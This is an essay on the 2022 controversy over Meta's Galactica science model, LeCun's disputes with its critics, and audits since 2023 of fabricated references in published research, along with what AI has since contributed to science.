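On Twitter, Galactica's critics often mixed three charges: that the model wrote false things, that Meta had oversold it, and that tools like it would damage science. LeCun hardly disputed the errors, and his answers on overselling were weak. He had a better case on the damage to science, which was only a prediction in November 2022. Fabricated references have since spread through published papers, much as Michael Black expected, but they are still a tiny share of all references, and Galactica itself probably contributed little to their spread.

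### Errors that sounded right

Black wrote that Galactica's answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, complained that it mixed truth and invention "so finely we can no longer recognize the difference". This is a more serious objection than a high error rate. Readers can ignore a source that is nearly always wrong, but they have to check everything in one that is mostly right if its false statements look like the true ones.

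Other critics were blunter. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, called Galactica "just a random bullshit generator", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Emily Bender, a linguist at the same university, argued that a language model has information only about how word forms are distributed in its training text. AI Business reported that the software engineer Grady Booch called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale".

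Calling Galactica "random" was unfair, because it could write out two-thirds of a list of well-known equations. A commenter on *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* posted an unedited Galactica article that competently introduced word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Bender may be right about what a language model learns, but the distribution of words in physics textbooks reflects a lot of physics, so we can't tell from her argument how often the model will be wrong.

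In a comment on the same blog entry, LeCun described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what a scientist might type next. He did not claim that its output was reliable. This fits his earlier comparison with driver assistance, in which the author stays in control and answers for the result. When the journalist Tristan Greene objected that the model could produce dangerous nonsense, LeCun replied that Greene was wrong to assume journalists and academics were incompetent, since they find out what is true for a living. Greene answered that well-meaning ones would get fooled anyway, and that he could not write accurate information as fast as an AI could put out misinformation. Much of the later evidence bears on this disagreement, because LeCun's defence works only if people can check the text as fast as it is produced.

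### Did Meta oversell it?

On launch day, LeCun had promised much more than a predictive keyboard when he wrote that Galactica would generate a paper. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, told LeCun that the launch-day post had given him the impression that the system wrote the whole paper.

LeCun also complained that many people posting quick trials on Twitter were not using the tool as its designers intended. Ernest Davis replied that the home page should not then have invited people to submit titles for wiki articles. LeCun asked whether screwdriver manufacturers should have to stop people from hammering nails with them. Davis said no, but added that they shouldn't advertise screwdrivers for hammering nails. Davis was right about this, since his own two prompts had followed the page's suggestion.

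LeCun had a stronger reply to the people who had asked for articles on crushed glass or the benefits of antisemitism. He said condemning Galactica for the results was like banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. Gelman thought such prompts were a legitimate way to find weaknesses, and LeCun had said that finding weaknesses was a purpose of the demo. Even if the comparison is fair, it applies only to users who ask for something harmful. Black had asked an ordinary question about his own field, and Galactica made up a paper in response.

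After the demo closed, LeCun posted: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His irritation had some basis. He said that most of the critiques came from people who had never tried the model and that some accused his colleagues of ill intent.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a middle position in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He found the technical work impressive and asked for less vitriol towards the people who did it. But he saw a risk of large-scale fakery and wished Meta had assessed benefits and harms more thoroughly before putting the demo online, perhaps through trials with limited access. Ng also reported LeCun's argument that the long-feared misuse of language models had largely not happened. That was a fair description of 2022, but it was weak evidence about open release because, as The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI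 had opened up GPT-3 only gradually and taken measures against misuse.

### Why ChatGPT got a warmer welcome

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed its demo. Users soon found that ChatGPT made things up too, but it still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat.

One difference between the two models was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so it could take follow-up questions, decline some requests and sometimes admit a mistake. Galactica wrote an article under whatever heading it was given. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*, argued that ChatGPT had reached a "threshold of reliability" that Meta's models had not, despite its remaining faults. LeCun told reporters in January 2023 that ChatGPT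 was "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together". He meant to deflate the excitement, but "well put together" also reasonably describes what Galactica was not.

OpenAI also promised less than Meta. In its announcement, it clearly described the hallucination problem and called a fix "challenging". Meta had also posted warnings, but it put them next to an offer of access to what humanity knows about the universe.

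The scholarly setting probably mattered too. A poor poem or dinner idea from a chatbot does little harm, but a reference is useless unless the work exists. Meta had also invited the people best able to spot mistakes in scientific text to try Galactica.

Ng attributed part of the hostility to distrust of Meta, whose social networks had helped to spread disinformation. He noted that Stability AI, a much lesser-known company, had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. LeCun also thought that some of the worst reactions came from prejudice against Meta. Meta's reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers received its Llama model enthusiastically only three months later. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but training and setting seem the most important, since they shaped what a new user saw in the first few minutes.

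### The argument over who killed it

LeCun and Black returned to the subject on X in August 2024, Naik reported for Analytics India Magazine. LeCun accused Marcus, Booch and Black of having killed Galactica with prophecies of doom. He wrote that science publishing "was not hurt by the availability of LLMs, let alone destroyed", and that if anything the models had helped.

Black replied that LeCun had killed Galactica himself by promising that it would produce a paper with relevant references. He also doubted that the public can tell a demo from a product when Meta releases it on a slick website. But he did not want to stop the technology. He used language models in his own research and called for more work on them, along with safeguards for public trust and new ethics rules for scientific publishing.

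LeCun wrote in comments on Gelman's blog that the Papers with Code team was "so distraught by the reaction" that it took the demo down itself, without an order from Meta's public relations staff or research management. This is the most direct public statement about who made the decision, although Ross Taylor's later hint at undisclosed reasons leaves some doubt. If LeCun's account is right, the criticism did end the demo, but much of that criticism was a response to claims that he and Meta had made.

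### Fabricated references since 2023

Some of the critics' forecasts are easier to test than others. Marcus called Galactica a possible "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation" if nobody stopped it. Meta did stop the demo, so that prediction was never tested directly. Black predicted more specifically that generated text would slip into real submissions and be hard to detect, that real researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote, and that other papers would repeat those citations.

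Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his team published the largest biomedical audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz described the work to a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team ran automated checks on more than 125 million references in 2,471,758 open-access papers. Independent reviewers checked a set of the results and put the system's accuracy at 91%.

Three smaller audits looked at computer science:

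- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed the results of GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. GPTZero had scanned most of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and its staff then checked each suspect reference.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined two years of papers from three conferences on language processing.
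- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered research on computing education, including two years of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium. After checking 464 suspect references by hand, the researchers counted only 30 as hallucinated.

| Papers checked | Fabricated references | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers | About 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023, and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026 | 林 |
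| 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in 53 papers | *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* |
| All papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | One or more in nearly 300 papers, half of them at EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium | 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 | *Testing Our Foundations* |

The rates are low. Topaz's figure for early 2026 works out to roughly one reference in 9,000, and at most about one paper in 175. But that figure had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, and the computer science audits also found increases where they compared years.

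*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and put the number of hallucinated citations in 2025 at 146,932. If all of those came from the papers it checked, the rate for that year was above one in 760, more than ten times Topaz's. The inclusion of preprints, which authors post before peer review, may explain part of the gap, as may different rules for what counts as fabricated. These differences make the exact rate uncertain, though it has clearly risen.

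Black was also right that fabricated references would name real researchers. In the worst paper Topaz described, a 2025 article on a narrow area of surgery, 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated, and they named real experts in the field. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the scholar Sarah Richardson saw invented citations in her students' work, then heard from a journal editor about one involving her own work. Sometimes the researchers are invented too. Maiberg's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) reports on nonexistent authors with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

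Some of this looks like mass production. Topaz found that one journal had published eleven papers by the same two authors within a year. The papers ranged over several unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references. In November 2022, Simon Greenhill, another critic quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, had called Galactica a great service to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

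None of the audits shows that language models caused every fabricated reference. Topaz said that his audit established the problem but not its cause, and that paper mills and changes in indexing and peer review had probably contributed. The timing is consistent with language models being a cause, though. Chatbots came into wide use in 2023, biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the rate of fabricated references began to climb steeply in mid-2024. So LeCun's statement that publishing "was not hurt" was much easier to defend in August 2024 than it is now.

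It is hard to blame Galactica for much of this, since few people could run the large version after the demo closed. In November 2022, The Decoder had predicted that researchers would turn to general models that might be less accurate, and that stopping work on Galactica would not solve the problem. Black had identified a real danger, but closing the demo did little to prevent it.

### Can checking keep up?

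LeCun's view that authors remain responsible has plenty of support. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that US federal rules already allow institutions to treat an invented citation as misconduct in certain situations. But even careful people miss fake citations. Topaz began his audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary of his own. He knew about hallucination and checked all the references, but an editor still found a fake one that the chatbot had inserted. At NeurIPS, three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers found to contain fake citations.

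Few journals correct the record afterwards. When Topaz's team checked, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted, and other papers were still citing some of them. Review articles, which doctors rely on when they write treatment guidelines, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types.

Moderators at arXiv do not systematically check reference lists, but they reject a disproportionate share of manuscripts with invented references, presumably because those manuscripts have other faults. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations still get through moderation. In autumn 2026 arXiv also capped the number of papers each person may submit. *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026) linked this decision to a surge of low-quality work written with AI.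 The cap limits the volume of submissions, including those from honest and productive authors, but does not check their contents.

Reviewers use language models as well. *AI-assisted peer review* cites an estimate that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. These figures are old, and they don't show whether a reviewer had a model tidy up a sound report or write the whole thing.

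Most scientists who write with AI apparently do so without leaving a detectable fake reference. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and estimated in 2025 that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. That is many times the share of papers in which Topaz's team found a fabricated reference. But a real reference can still be a poor choice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that even the real references in papers with invented citations favoured productive and highly cited authors more than those in similar papers from the same month and field. Galactica was similarly biased towards popular papers.

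### What science has gained

LeCun also said that language models had helped science, and he has a good case on this point. AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, which is far beyond what Galactica could do. Writing proofs also suits a system that sometimes makes things up, because mathematicians can check every step, and programs such as Lean can do it automatically.

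AI has even improved on people at one of the tasks Galactica did badly, writing encyclopedia articles. In 2024 the research organisation FutureHouse tested WikiCrow, a system that looks up papers and writes cited articles about human genes. Expert graders who did not know which text was which found fewer unsupported statements in WikiCrow's articles than in Wikipedia's on the same genes. This supports the Galactica team's hope that a machine could write useful reference articles, but WikiCrow relied on retrieval, which the team had left for later.
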